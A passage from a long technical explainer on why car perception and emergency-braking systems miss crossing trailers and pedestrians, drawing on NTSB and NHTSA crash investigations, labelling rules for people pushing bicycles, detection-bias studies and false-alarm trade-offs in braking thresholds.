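Before the truck is straight ahead, its movement adds to the closing speed, but too little to be much use. When the front of the truck is 100 metres ahead and 6 metres to the left, a crossing speed of 11 mph adds about 0.7 mph. A 1% error in the car's measurement of its own speed would be as large.

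The side road at Williston meets the highway at 109 degrees, so the truck was not crossing at exactly 90 degrees. If it was doing 11 mph in line with the side road, about 3.6 mph of that was along the highway. That is still much closer to the speed of a stationary road sign than to the speed of the traffic the radar was built to follow.

Many stationary objects on highways reflect radio waves, including signs, bridges and guardrails. A car that braked for all of them would be unusable, so designers program the software to ignore most stationary reflections. Height could help tell a trailer from a sign, but car radars of the time measured it poorly. From a bumper half a metre above the road, a sign hanging 5 metres up is about 2.6 degrees above the horizontal at a distance of 100 metres, and the roof of a trailer 4.1 metres high is about 2.1 degrees above it at the same distance. A trailer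 also has open space beneath it, as a sign does. At Williston the gap was large enough for the Tesla's hood to pass under the trailer.

Musk's remark is therefore consistent with the physics. It also means that the software may have discarded a strong radar reflection from the trailer, though the surviving data cannot confirm this.

### Braking only when camera and radar agreed

According to the NTSB, when the cruise control was on, the Tesla's AEB could also brake for an object in the car's path that the camera had detected but could not classify as a vehicle, but only if the radar had detected the object too. NHTSA also said that the system was meant to avoid stationary objects in the car's path when the cruise control was on.

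Under this rule, a failure in either the camera or the radar system was enough to prevent braking. The car would not have braked if the image was saturated, however strong the radar reflection, or if the radar software discarded the trailer as a sign, even with a perfect image.

Suppose, for illustration, that a camera detects 60% of unusual obstacles in time, a radar detects 50%, and their failures are independent. A car that brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle will brake for 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of them. If it brakes when either sensor detects something, it will brake for 80%, but also for every false alarm from either sensor.

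The feature for unclassified objects also complicates the finding that the system "was not designed to" identify the truck, because a trailer that already fills the lane is an object in the car's path as well as a crossing vehicle. The NTSB did not explain why this feature failed to respond. The camera may have missed the trailer against the sky, but other possible causes do not involve the sky. The radar software may have discarded the trailer, the trailer may have entered the lane too late, or the car may have been going too fast for the feature to work.

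### NHTSA's track tests

On June 28, 2016, NHTSA opened defect investigation PE16-007, which covered 43,781 Tesla Model S and Model X cars from the 2014 to 2016 model years. For the investigation, the agency tested a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 on a track in Ohio that summer. *A Test Track Evaluation of Tesla Model S and Mercedes C300* (Forkenbrock, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) describes the tests in detail.

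For the crossing tests, the researchers used a foam dummy about the size of a Smart ForTwo, a very small car. It sat on a low robotic platform and contained both reflective and absorbing materials so that it would look like a real car on radar. In some trials it came from the left and crossed at 15 mph, while the test car approached at 15, 25 or 35 mph. In others it came from the opposite direction and turned left in front of the test car, as the truck had at Williston. The researchers timed some runs so that the dummy would clear the car by about half a metre, and others so that the two would collide unless the car braked.

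Neither car ever braked automatically, and every run timed for a collision ended in one. The Tesla gave no warning in any of the crossing tests. The Mercedes gave a warning in four runs, but the earliest came less than 0.9 seconds before impact and the latest 0.02 seconds before. Turning the Tesla's cruise control and steering assistance on or off made no difference.

Both cars did much better when they approached a dummy from behind. At up to 25 mph, the Tesla avoided a stationary dummy in every trial. Like a crossing truck, that dummy had no speed along the road, so the Tesla did not ignore all stationary objects. It could brake for one that looked like the back of a car. This supports NHTSA's account of the camera's training and means that Musk's remark about the radar is an incomplete explanation.

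These results show that a Tesla could fail to respond to a crossing vehicle even without a white trailer. They are less informative about a trailer that already blocks the lane. The dummy was short and crossed quickly, so its front entered the test car's path only about a third of a second before impact. At Williston, the truck was probably in the way for two or three seconds. The researchers did not try a long trailer standing across the lane, which they would have needed to test the feature for unclassified objects properly. The highest speed in the crossing tests was also less than half the Tesla's speed at Williston.

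One of the rear-end tests does suggest that lighting could affect the Tesla. With its cruise control off, the car followed a dummy at 25 mph until the dummy braked. Clouds hid the sun in two of the four runs, and the Tesla braked automatically in both, hitting the dummy at less than 5 mph. In the other two runs, the sun cast a shadow beside the dummy, and the Tesla did not brake automatically, hitting the dummy at 15.9 and 20 mph. Forkenbrock and colleagues called the shadows a potential contributing factor. But in a similar test at 35 mph with the cruise control and steering assistance on, all three runs had a shadow, and the cruise control failed to slow the car in time in only one. The evidence is thin and concerns shadows on the road, but it makes it easier to believe that light could have mattered at Williston.

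### Why NHTSA found no defect

NHTSA closed the investigation on January 19, 2017, without identifying a defect in the design or performance of AEB or Autopilot. It had asked a dozen car manufacturers and several major suppliers about their AEB systems, and none said that their systems through the 2016 model year were designed to brake for crossing vehicles. By that standard, the Tesla's AEB was in line with the best in the industry, and no one should have expected it to prevent a crash like the one at Williston.

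Engineers had known about this limit for years. In an NHTSA-sponsored project, researchers had tried to develop test methods for automatic braking, including tests with crossing vehicles. They concluded in their 2011 final report that no system they tested could respond reliably to crossing vehicles. The target was in the sensors' view too briefly, and the systems usually recognised it very late or never. The researchers also worried that tuning the brakes for such cases would cause more false activations.

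NHTSA compared the car with its intended design and with competitors' cars, and by both standards the failure to brake was normal. The agency identified no defect, but it did not establish that the car could detect trailers or determine which sensor had failed. It also wrote that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect existed.

The same report contains a statistic that people have often cited in Autopilot's defence, but it has little bearing on the Williston crash. NHTSA calculated that the rate of crashes in which airbags deployed fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. The rates cover all the miles the cars drove, whether or not Autopilot was on. Only about a third of the cars had driven any miles before the installation, so the two rates come partly from different cars.

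### The same kind of crash before sunrise

On March 1, 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under the side of a trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the car's 50-year-old driver. The truck had come out of a farm driveway and was crossing the southbound lanes of US 441 to turn north. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) describes a crash similar enough to the one in Williston to serve as a rough test of the rival explanations.

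| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time and light | 4:36 p.m., clear, sun high and behind the car | 6:17 a.m., clear, 27 minutes before sunrise |
| Car | 2015 Model S | 2018 Model 3 |
| Forward sensors | One camera and one radar | Three cameras and a radar |
| Speed of the car | 74 mph | 69 mph |
| Speed of the truck | Unknown | About 11 mph |
| Warning or automatic braking | None | None |
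| Camera images of the crash | None recovered | Video of about the last 6 seconds |

The light was much dimmer in this crash, which happened four minutes before the start of civil twilight, the period before sunrise when people can usually manage outdoors without lamps. There was no artificial lighting near the intersection. Some daylight was already in the sky, but the car was heading south, away from the brightest part of the dawn. That sky could hardly have saturated the cameras as a bright afternoon sky might. The NTSB does not state the trailer's colour, but it notes the red-and-white reflective tape along the trailer's lower edge, which federal rules require.

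The car also had newer equipment, including eight cameras, three of them facing forward. Tesla had stopped fitting Mobileye's chips to new cars in late 2016, so a peculiarity of Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip cannot explain the miss. Tesla had also revised its software after Williston, including the way it used radar.

The car had enough time to brake. The Tesla hit the trailer just behind its midpoint, about 42 feet back from the front of the truck. At 11 mph, the front of the truck would have crossed the Tesla's path about 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was 80 metres away. Stopping from 69 mph under firm braking takes about 68 metres.

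This time investigators had video from the car's forward camera, which according to the NTSB shows the truck crossing the highway ahead. The board concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action. The camera had therefore recorded the truck clearly enough for a person to see, which is strong evidence that the problem lay in the software that interpreted the images.

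Tesla told the NTSB that the vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck", and that no camera detection ever matched a radar detection. The word "consistently" suggests that the software detected the truck in some images and lost it in others. AEB required matching detections from both kinds of sensor, so it could not brake. Tesla also said that it had not designed the collision warning and AEB to respond to crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed.

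The second crash considerably weakens the explanation that a bright sky hid the trailer. Two Teslas with different cameras and different vision software failed in the same way, one in bright sunshine and the other before dawn, so a bright sky was not necessary for such a miss. In both crashes, a trailer was crossing the road side-on in front of a system built to follow traffic.

But the Delray Beach crash does not rule out that the bright sky contributed to the crash three years earlier. Cameras also have difficulty in poor light, so the software could have missed one trailer because of glare and the other because of dim light. Two fatal crashes are also a very selective sample. Autopilot may have slowed for other crossing trucks without anyone reporting it, and the NTSB gives no figures on how often that happened.

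### What supports the sky explanation

The direct evidence for the "white truck against the sky" explanation is one sentence that Tesla published less than two months after the crash. The sentence is worth taking seriously because Tesla had better access to the car's data than anyone else. But Tesla also had an interest in attributing the crash to unusual lighting, since a system that could not handle crossing traffic in any light would have been more worrying. Tesla gave no measurement of contrast and did not explain how it knew what the camera had recorded.

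The NTSB did not adopt the explanation, although Tesla was a party to its investigation. Its report covers the weather, the sun's position and glare, but does not discuss the trailer's contrast with the sky. NHTSA likewise based its technical account on the target's shape and direction of travel, not its colour.

Crossing traffic was an ordinary hazard on both roads. The five-mile stretch of US 441 around the Delray Beach crash had 34 intersecting roads and driveways. Intersection crashes made up 36% of crashes in a study the NTSB cites. Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them turn it on wherever it detected lane markings.

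The white trailer and the bright sky may have contributed to the Williston crash, but the Tesla might well have hit a dark green trailer too. The evidence for the design limit as a cause is much stronger, because it includes the manufacturers' own descriptions, the track tests and a second crash in different light.

Engineers could have tested Tesla's explanation by parking a white trailer and a dark one across a test track, driving a 2015 Model S towards each under bright and overcast skies, and logging the camera and radar detections separately. If the camera had missed only the white trailer, and only under the bright sky, the result would have supported the explanation. NHTSA's track tests did not include such a comparison.

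## People and objects that learned detectors rarely see in training

Mobileye trained the camera chip in the Williston Tesla on pictures of the backs of vehicles, which look quite different from the side of a trailer. Pedestrians and bicycles are both common in training images, but people pushing bicycles are hard to detect because they appear much less often and a detector with a fixed list of labels usually has no label for the combination.

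From the side, a person pushing a bicycle has a pedestrian's head and torso, but the wheels and frame look like part of a cyclist, so the network divides its score between the two labels. It might give "cyclist" 0.45 and "pedestrian" 0.41 in one image, then reverse the order a moment later when a leg moves behind a wheel. *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2017 survey, noted that detectors could confuse cyclists and pedestrians because the two "differ only via their context and semantics" and because there were few training examples.

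### Labelling rules that disagree

Training treats the labels chosen by human annotators as correct, and annotators follow written rules that differ between datasets. *CorrMem* (2026), a paper on getting image models to follow such rules, reproduces two sets, one from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, and one from Cityscapes, a collection of street images recorded mostly in German cities.

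Waymo's annotators label a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and draw a box around only the person. The bicycle gets no box because the labeling rules exclude bicycles without a rider. Once the person is in the riding position, annotators draw one box around both and label it "cyclist".

Under the Cityscapes rules, the label for a human is "person" if they would walk to move one metre. This includes someone pushing a bicycle or standing beside one with both legs on the same side.

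*SemanticKITTI* (2019), which labels individual lidar points, counts a human within arm's reach of a bicycle as a bicyclist. It does not separate riders from their bicycles, because a single lidar scan has too few points to show where one ends and the other begins. The dashcam dataset *D²-City* (2019) gives people and bicycles separate boxes and uses a shared number to link riders to whatever they are riding.

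| Dataset | Person pushing a bicycle | Person riding a bicycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo (boxes) | Pedestrian, without the bicycle | Cyclist, one box around both |
| Cityscapes | Person, without the bicycle | Not a person, by the walking test |
| *SemanticKITTI* | Bicyclist | Bicyclist |
| *D²-City* | Person and bicycle, two boxes | Person and bicycle, two linked boxes |

KITTI, whose recordings SemanticKITTI builds on, has eight object classes. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) reports 4,486 pedestrians and 1,627 cyclists in the dataset. KITTI has no class for a bicycle alone, only a catch-all called "misc".

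The nuScenes dataset, recorded in Boston and Singapore, has a bicycle class. Its companion set of still images, nuImages, also tags each bicycle as with or without a rider. Dataset Ninja, a site that catalogues datasets, counts 8,075 bicycles with a rider and 28,036 without. The tag does not distinguish a bicycle that someone is pushing from a parked one.

More detailed annotation rules help only up to a point. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) describes a common rule that anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian. The rule settles how to label a cyclist waiting at a traffic light, but in many images the foot is hidden or too blurred to judge. Longer rulebooks also cause mistakes because annotators cannot remember everything in them.

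A standard from the automotive body ASAM lets annotators record a relation between a pedestrian and a bicycle, such as that the person is pushing it. A detector can use this information only if its developers train it to output relations as well as bounding boxes.

The choice of rule affects test scores too. Benchmarks commonly count a person as detected only if the detector's box and the annotators' box overlap by more than half, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a person seen from the side is 0.6 metres wide, the bicycle is 1.8 metres long and both boxes are equally tall. If the annotators draw a box around only the person and the detector draws one around the person and the bicycle, the overlap is 0.6 ÷ 1.8, or 33%, so the benchmark records a miss even though the detector found the person.

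The rule can also affect path prediction. In *nuScenes* (2020), moving pedestrians average 1.3 metres per second and moving bicycles average 4. A predictor that relied on those averages would forecast about 4 metres of travel in three seconds for a pedestrian and 12 for a cyclist.

### How a good average hides a rare class

Suppose a test set contains 100,000 road users, 100 of whom are pushing bicycles. A detector finds 98% of everyone else but only 20% of the people pushing bicycles.

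| | Number | Found | Share found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People pushing bicycles | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All other road users | 99,900 | 97,902 | 98% |
| Total | 100,000 | 97,922 | 97.9% |

If the detector found all 80 of the missing people, its overall score would rise from 97.9% to 98.0%. Improving detection of everyone else by a tenth of a percentage point would raise the score slightly more, because the detector would find about 100 more road users.

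The same thing happens during training, although the training program measures error differently. For classification, a common measure is −ln *p*, where *p* is the score the network gives to the correct label. If *p* is 0.95 for ordinary road users and 0.1 for people pushing bicycles, the errors are about 0.051 and 2.3. Each person pushing a bicycle therefore adds about 45 times as much error as an ordinary road user, but these people are so rare that they contribute only about 4% of the total. Raising the ordinary score from 0.950 to 0.952 would reduce the total as much as eliminating the error on people pushing bicycles. All the labels share most of the network's adjustable numbers, so the frequent examples largely determine how those numbers change.

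Developers can give rare examples more weight in training. If each error on a person pushing a bicycle counted 20 times, these errors would make up nearly half of the total training error. The network might then memorise the few examples it was shown, or start labelling ordinary cyclists as people on foot. Developers also need to know which examples to weight. Waymo's rules for labelling boxes class a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, so neither the training program nor a score for each class would reveal a problem with this group.

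Real driving datasets contain far more examples of some road users than of others. The *data card nuScenes* lists 208,240 boxes around adult pedestrians, 2,066 around children and 787 around animals. Children account for about one in 560 of all boxes. The nuScenes detection benchmark reduced 23 classes to 10 by merging similar ones and removing those with fewer than 10,000 labels, so neither children nor animals have a class of their own.

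Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, examined more than 90,000 people in six widely used datasets. Children, wheelchair users and people on personal mobility devices were extremely under-represented.

Nobody has published why Uber's classifier changed its labels in Tempe, and its training data, labelling rules and scores are not public. Any link between the training data and the crash is therefore an inference. A shortage of pushed bicycles in that data is a reasonable guess, and Uber's annotators may also have followed inconsistent rules. But the classifier was probably working mostly from lidar points, and SemanticKITTI reports that a single scan may not separate a person from a bicycle. In that case, more training examples would have helped less than a denser scan or a few seconds of accumulated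 points.

### Reflective clothing at night

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested whether reflective clothing, which is meant to make people easier to see, can cause cars to fail to detect them. They did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that car insurers fund. They drove three 2023 SUVs at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing a dark track. All three cars used cameras to detect pedestrians, and two also had radar.

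The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Strips in those positions help human drivers recognise a walking person's movement. The researchers also varied the lighting at the crosswalk from none to 20 lux, the level US federal guidance recommends.

The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one of its 53 runs. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The table shows how much these two cars slowed before impact with their low beams on, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A figure below 100% means the car hit the dummy in at least one run.

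| Car and crosswalk lighting | Black | Black with reflective strips | Reflective jacket | White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 0% | 53% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 0% | 58% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 0% | 62% | 32% |

In the first two columns, the Mazda slowed by 84% for a dummy in black under the brightest lights, but it did not slow at all when the same kind of clothing had reflective strips. Darkness cannot explain that difference. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have treated the strips as separate fragments instead of a complete human form. Strong reflections could also have saturated parts of the image. The manufacturers' training data are not public, so the test cannot show whether a lack of training examples of people in reflective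 strips was the cause.

Each figure is an average of at most six runs, so the smaller differences are unreliable. For example, the Honda slowed more for white clothing at 10 lux than at 20, which could easily be chance. But the results for the strips were zero for both cars at every light level. The Subaru's results show that a car on sale in 2023 could handle almost all of these conditions.

Road workers usually wear strips on bright orange or yellow material rather than black, and Kidd and Spivey left open whether this clothing would cause the same failure. AAA tested it later that year for *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025). It drove a Honda Accord, a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3 at 25 mph towards a dummy in the most visible class of US safety clothing. By day, the cars avoided the dummy in 95% of runs. At night, the effect of the clothing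 ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

In AAA's 2019 tests, no car avoided the dummy at night, but in 2025 the cars avoided it in 60% of comparable runs. Dummies in standard tests have to look human to several kinds of sensor, but they do not vary much. IIHS normally dresses its dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey worry that such standards may encourage manufacturers to develop systems that work well for little beyond what is tested.

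### Children, skin tone and people seen from the side

Car tests measure the whole system, from sensors to brakes. Researchers can measure missed detections more directly by running detectors on street images and comparing their boxes with those drawn by human annotators. The images can include far more people than car tests can, but researchers usually run publicly available detectors on them instead of the software in production cars.

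In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight detectors on 8,311 images from four test sets. They labelled the age of 20,115 pedestrians, of whom only 591 were children. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. They missed a higher share of both groups at night.

| Average share missed | Day | Night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
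| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |

Several of these detectors were already old when the study came out, so the miss rates are now mainly of historical interest, and the pattern across detectors is more useful. Better detectors missed fewer adults and fewer children, but the ratio of the children's miss rate to the adults' was much higher. CSP, one of the weakest, missed 38% of adults and 50% of children, while Faster R-CNN, one of the best, missed 5% of adults and 26% of children.

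A shortage of children in the training data may be part of the explanation, but children are also smaller, so their bounding boxes contain fewer pixels. The pedestrians that the detectors missed generally had small boxes. Li and colleagues did not separate the effect of size from that of the training data.

Evidence on whether skin tone affects detection is mixed. Li and colleagues found that detectors missed an average of 30.2% of people with light skin and 29.7% of people with dark skin, which was not a statistically significant difference. An earlier study by Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), which used different detectors, found that they performed worse on people with darker skin. Li and colleagues also found almost no difference between women and men by day, but at night the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

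Detection also depends on which way a pedestrian is facing. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors, including versions of the recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of the pedestrians on average. Most people crossing in front of a car are seen from the side, and the miss rate for people seen from the side was 3 percentage points higher than for people facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than for people facing away.

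Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that the miss rate rose by about 21 percentage points on average when a pedestrian's ankle, knee or hip was hidden, compared with 12 for a shoulder, elbow or wrist. A bicycle between a pedestrian and the camera partly covers the legs, so these results suggest that people pushing bicycles would be harder to detect, but the researchers did not test that case separately.

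Their results also show that rarity is only part of the problem. The detectors missed people seen from the side more often than people seen from behind, even though side views were slightly more common in the images. They also missed people with straight elbows more often than people with bent ones, even though straight elbows were three times as common. A straight-armed person seen from the side is narrow, so the detectors may have less to recognise. Adding more such images to the training data might therefore help less than developers hope.

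There is better evidence that wheelchair users are scarce in the data than that detectors miss them. Labelling them also poses a problem similar to labelling people pushing bicycles. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) treats a wheelchair as a vehicle and its user as a rider, in the same group as motorcyclists. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) includes an example specification that does the same but adds a wheelchair tag so that the software can make an exception when predicting speed.

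### Detecting occupied space without naming the object

A car does not need to identify an object to avoid driving into it. Developers can therefore use occupancy detection, in which the software estimates which parts of the space around the car are occupied, whatever is in them.

The software divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates the probability that each one contains something solid. In a simple lidar calculation, a cell might start with odds of 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. Each laser pulse that reflects from the cell multiplies the odds by 2.5, and each pulse that passes through it halves them. After three reflections, the odds are about 15.6 to 1, or a 94% chance. The calculation doesn't use object labels, so a pushed bicycle, a sofa and a fallen tree all register as obstacles.

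With cameras, a network has to estimate from the images which cells are occupied. Developers can train it on drives recorded with both cameras and lidar, using the lidar measurements as the correct answers. People do not have to name every object, so training depends much less on labelling rules. But the network still learns from examples, and if few of them show a trailer standing across the road, it may estimate that the space is empty.

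The cells must also distinguish heights. Seen from above, a bridge and a trailer both cover the road, and only the height of the gap underneath shows whether a car fits through. A space 100 metres long, 50 metres wide and 4 metres high contains 2.5 million cells that are each 20 centimetres across. Halving the cells' width multiplies that number by eight.

Occupancy alone does not show where an object is going, so software could still treat a moving object as static, as Uber's did in Tempe. Developers can also have the network estimate a speed for each occupied cell, which would avoid that mistake if the estimates were accurate. The software would still lack information that a label provides, for instance that a child on the kerb may suddenly run. Occupancy also does not show whether an object is dangerous to hit, because even a plastic bag occupies cells.

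### Flagging unfamiliar objects

Another approach keeps the list of labels but adds a warning when an object fits none of them well. The simplest version marks an object as unfamiliar if its highest score is low, for example 0.3 for "vehicle" and less for everything else.

Many classifiers scale their scores to add up to 1, which can make this check fail. A sofa on the road may look only slightly like a vehicle but still receive a score of 0.9 for "vehicle" because it looks even less like a pedestrian or a bicycle. A more careful method uses the numbers that the network calculates just before the scores, which describe the object's appearance. Developers average these numbers across the training images for each label. On the road, the software measures how far a new object's numbers are from the nearest average and flags the object if the distance is too great.

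Software that flags unfamiliar objects has trouble avoiding false alarms because such objects are rare. Suppose one object in a thousand is unfamiliar, and the software flags 90% of those and 2% of the familiar ones. It would correctly flag 90 out of 100,000 objects and wrongly flag 1,998. Only about 4% of the flags would be right, so a car that braked for each one would brake mostly for familiar objects.

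A method that flags objects by their distance from familiar labels might miss a person pushing a bicycle, because the combination lies between two such labels and may be close to both. Close scores for "pedestrian" and "cyclist" would be a more useful signal, at least for a predictor that uses all the label probabilities, such as the one Ivanovic and colleagues proposed. Neither method can flag an object if the detector never drew a box around it.

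### Finding, removing and simulating examples

Companies with many cars on the road can search their recordings for the cases their detectors handle badly. If one road user in a thousand were pushing a bicycle, annotators would have to label about ten million randomly chosen road users to collect 10,000 examples. If they used a search tool and one in ten of its candidates was correct, they would need to check only 100,000.

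Developers can begin the search in the car by programming the software to save a clip when something suggests an error, such as the driver braking hard when the software has detected no object, or an object's label changing repeatedly. Annotators label the clips, developers retrain the network on them, and the cars use the improved version to collect more. A trigger for changing labels would have fired several seconds before the impact in Tempe, so it would have saved a clip if a car had met the same situation earlier without crashing.

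nuImages used a simple form of this search. According to Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), in *nuScenes Revisited*, its creators chose about three quarters of its 93,000 images because a detector was uncertain about them, with a focus on bicycles and other rare classes, bad weather and darkness. They drew the rest evenly from the recordings to keep the collection representative. That second group matters, because uncertainty is a poor guide to objects that a detector misses completely. If the network confidently treats a trailer as sky, the image looks easy.

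Some developers remove difficult examples instead. Schwirten and colleagues measured how ambiguous each example was from the answers that annotators would probably give to the question of whether it showed a human being:

ambiguity = 1 − *d* × 2 × |*y* − 0.5|

Here *d* is the share of annotators who give a definite answer, and *y* is the share of those definite answers that are yes. If six out of ten annotators say yes, two say no and two cannot tell, then *d* is 0.8, *y* is 0.75 and the ambiguity is 0.6. The researchers trained one detector on all the images and another without the examples whose ambiguity was 0.65 or more. The second detector produced fewer false detections but missed slightly more people, especially those who were partly hidden.

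That is a bad tradeoff for people behind parked cars. The formula would not necessarily remove examples of people pushing bicycles, since annotators can agree that someone is human while disagreeing about whether they are a rider. But a developer who applied it to the choice between "pedestrian" and "rider" could delete many of the examples that the detector needs most.

Simulation avoids the search because developers can place a computer-generated person with a bicycle on any road, at any angle and in any light. The program also supplies the exact outline, so no annotators are needed. But generated images differ from real ones, and a network can do well on them and still fail on real images. Schwirten and colleagues note that generated images are also less diverse than real street scenes. To reproduce the IIHS failure, for example, a simulator would have to model how the reflective strips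 send headlight beams back and how the camera responds, and someone would first have to think of testing the strips.

### Vision-language and end-to-end models

Vision-language models learn from very large collections of images and text, so they are not limited to a short list of labels. Developers can prompt such a model to find "a person pushing a bicycle" or give it a written labelling rule. The model may succeed without any driving examples of that case, because its training data included the words and similar pictures from other settings.

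The written rules are still difficult to apply. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2025) presents a system in which one model outlines people according to Waymo's rules and another checks the outlines and flags errors for the first to correct. CorrMem adds a memory of past corrections, which the first model can use when processing a similar part of an image.

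CorrMem scores how closely the outlines match the correct ones, from 0 to 100 (a perfect match). Without the memory, the first attempt averaged 73.9 for pedestrians but only 29.2 for cyclists. The memory raised these scores to 78.9 and 40.6. The paper suggests that the memory may have helped more with cyclists because they involve recurring decisions, such as whether to include the bicycle and whether someone has dismounted.

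The cyclist test used only 30 images and an older model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.1 Terra scored 83.9 for pedestrians even without the memory, so current models would probably do better on cyclists too. A low score may also mean that the model outlined the rider but left out the bicycle, which matters much less for avoiding a crash than missing the cyclist entirely.

Slow response is a more serious obstacle to using such models in a moving car. A car at 45 mph travels 20 metres for each second a model takes to answer, and a system that checks and corrects its own work needs several answers per image. Developers can instead use a large model outside the car to search recordings or propose labels, then train a smaller, faster detector on the results. The smaller detector may not recognise everything the large model could.

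End-to-end driving models avoid the labelling question more completely. They turn sensor data into a path for the car and are often trained on recordings of human drivers. Drivers slow down for a person pushing a bicycle, so the network can learn to do the same without a correct label for that person.

Recordings used to train a network to imitate human drivers contain few encounters with unusual people or objects, and training minimises the average error across all clips. If one clip in a thousand shows a driver braking for something unusual, the network can brake too late in most of those clips and still imitate drivers almost perfectly in the rest. Developers can give the rare clips more weight, but they have to find them first. They may also struggle to tell whether the network braked for the person, the bicycle or the brake lights of the car in front, because it need not produce a list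 of objects for them to check.

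## False alarms and the decision to brake

After software detects a pedestrian and predicts her path, it still needs a rule for when to brake. Predictions can be wrong, and braking hard for a nonexistent hazard can cause a crash. Developers therefore require the software to reach a certain level of confidence before braking, and sometimes also to wait for a certain time. In Tempe, Uber's software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it not to brake hard in that situation, and it did not.

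### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the software estimates a probability *p* that the car will hit something unless it brakes hard. Let *H* be the harm that braking would prevent if the hazard is real, and *C* the harm that needless braking would do on average. Braking then does more good than harm if:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

If the crash would be 99 times as harmful as a needless hard stop, the car should brake whenever *p* is above 1%. With a truck close behind, needless braking is more dangerous, so the threshold should be higher.

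Waiting gives the software better evidence but leaves less distance to stop. Jones describes this trade-off for collision warning systems in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*. An earlier alert gives the driver more time, but it is more likely to be unnecessary, either because a sensor was wrong or because the hazard goes away by itself. For example, a pedestrian who steps off the kerb may stop and wait.

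A common compromise is to brake only if the hazard appears in several readings in a row. At ten readings a second, waiting for the second and third delays braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels 4 metres. Errors in successive readings are rarely independent, since a shadow that looks like an obstacle in one reading will probably look like one in the next. This makes three false hazards in a row more likely than they would be with independent errors. If 1% of readings contained a false hazard, independent errors would produce three in a row with a probability of one in a million.

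### Why most alarms are false

Like unfamiliar objects, emergencies are so rare that even a very accurate system produces mostly false alarms. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made this argument about warnings, and it applies equally to automatic braking. If *r* is the share of encounters that are emergencies, *d* the share of emergencies the system detects and *f* the share of harmless encounters that set off an alarm, then:

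share of alarms that are real = *dr* ÷ (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

The invented figures below are for ten million encounters between cars and pedestrians, of which 100 are emergencies.

| Threshold | Emergencies detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Medium | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| High | 80 | 100 | 44% |

At the low threshold, the system detects 99% of emergencies and wrongly reacts to only one harmless encounter in a thousand, yet 99% of its alarms are false.

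Moving from the high threshold to the medium one catches 15 more emergencies but adds 900 false alarms, or 60 for each extra emergency caught. Moving from medium to low catches only four more and adds 2,250 false alarms for each. Developers might reasonably accept the first change and reject the second. The low threshold may still be reasonable if the car responds only by easing off, because a false alarm then does little harm.

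Rare errors are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a system reacts wrongly to fewer than one in 100,000 harmless encounters, a developer would need about 300,000 such encounters without a false alarm. NHTSA's 2024 standard for AEB in new cars, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024), includes two tests for false activation. These track tests can expose a gross fault but provide almost no evidence about error rates as low as one in 100,000. The standard's deadline is September 2029, though *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes its timing and final form as uncertain.

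### Uber's emergency rules

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) or a jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, above 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). At 5 m/s³, deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to build from zero to 7 m/s².

In an emergency, the software began what Uber called action suppression. For one second, or until the operator took over, it held back the planned braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres.

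If the hazard was still there after one second, the software calculated whether braking within the two limits could prevent the collision. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without using its maximum braking to make the impact less severe.

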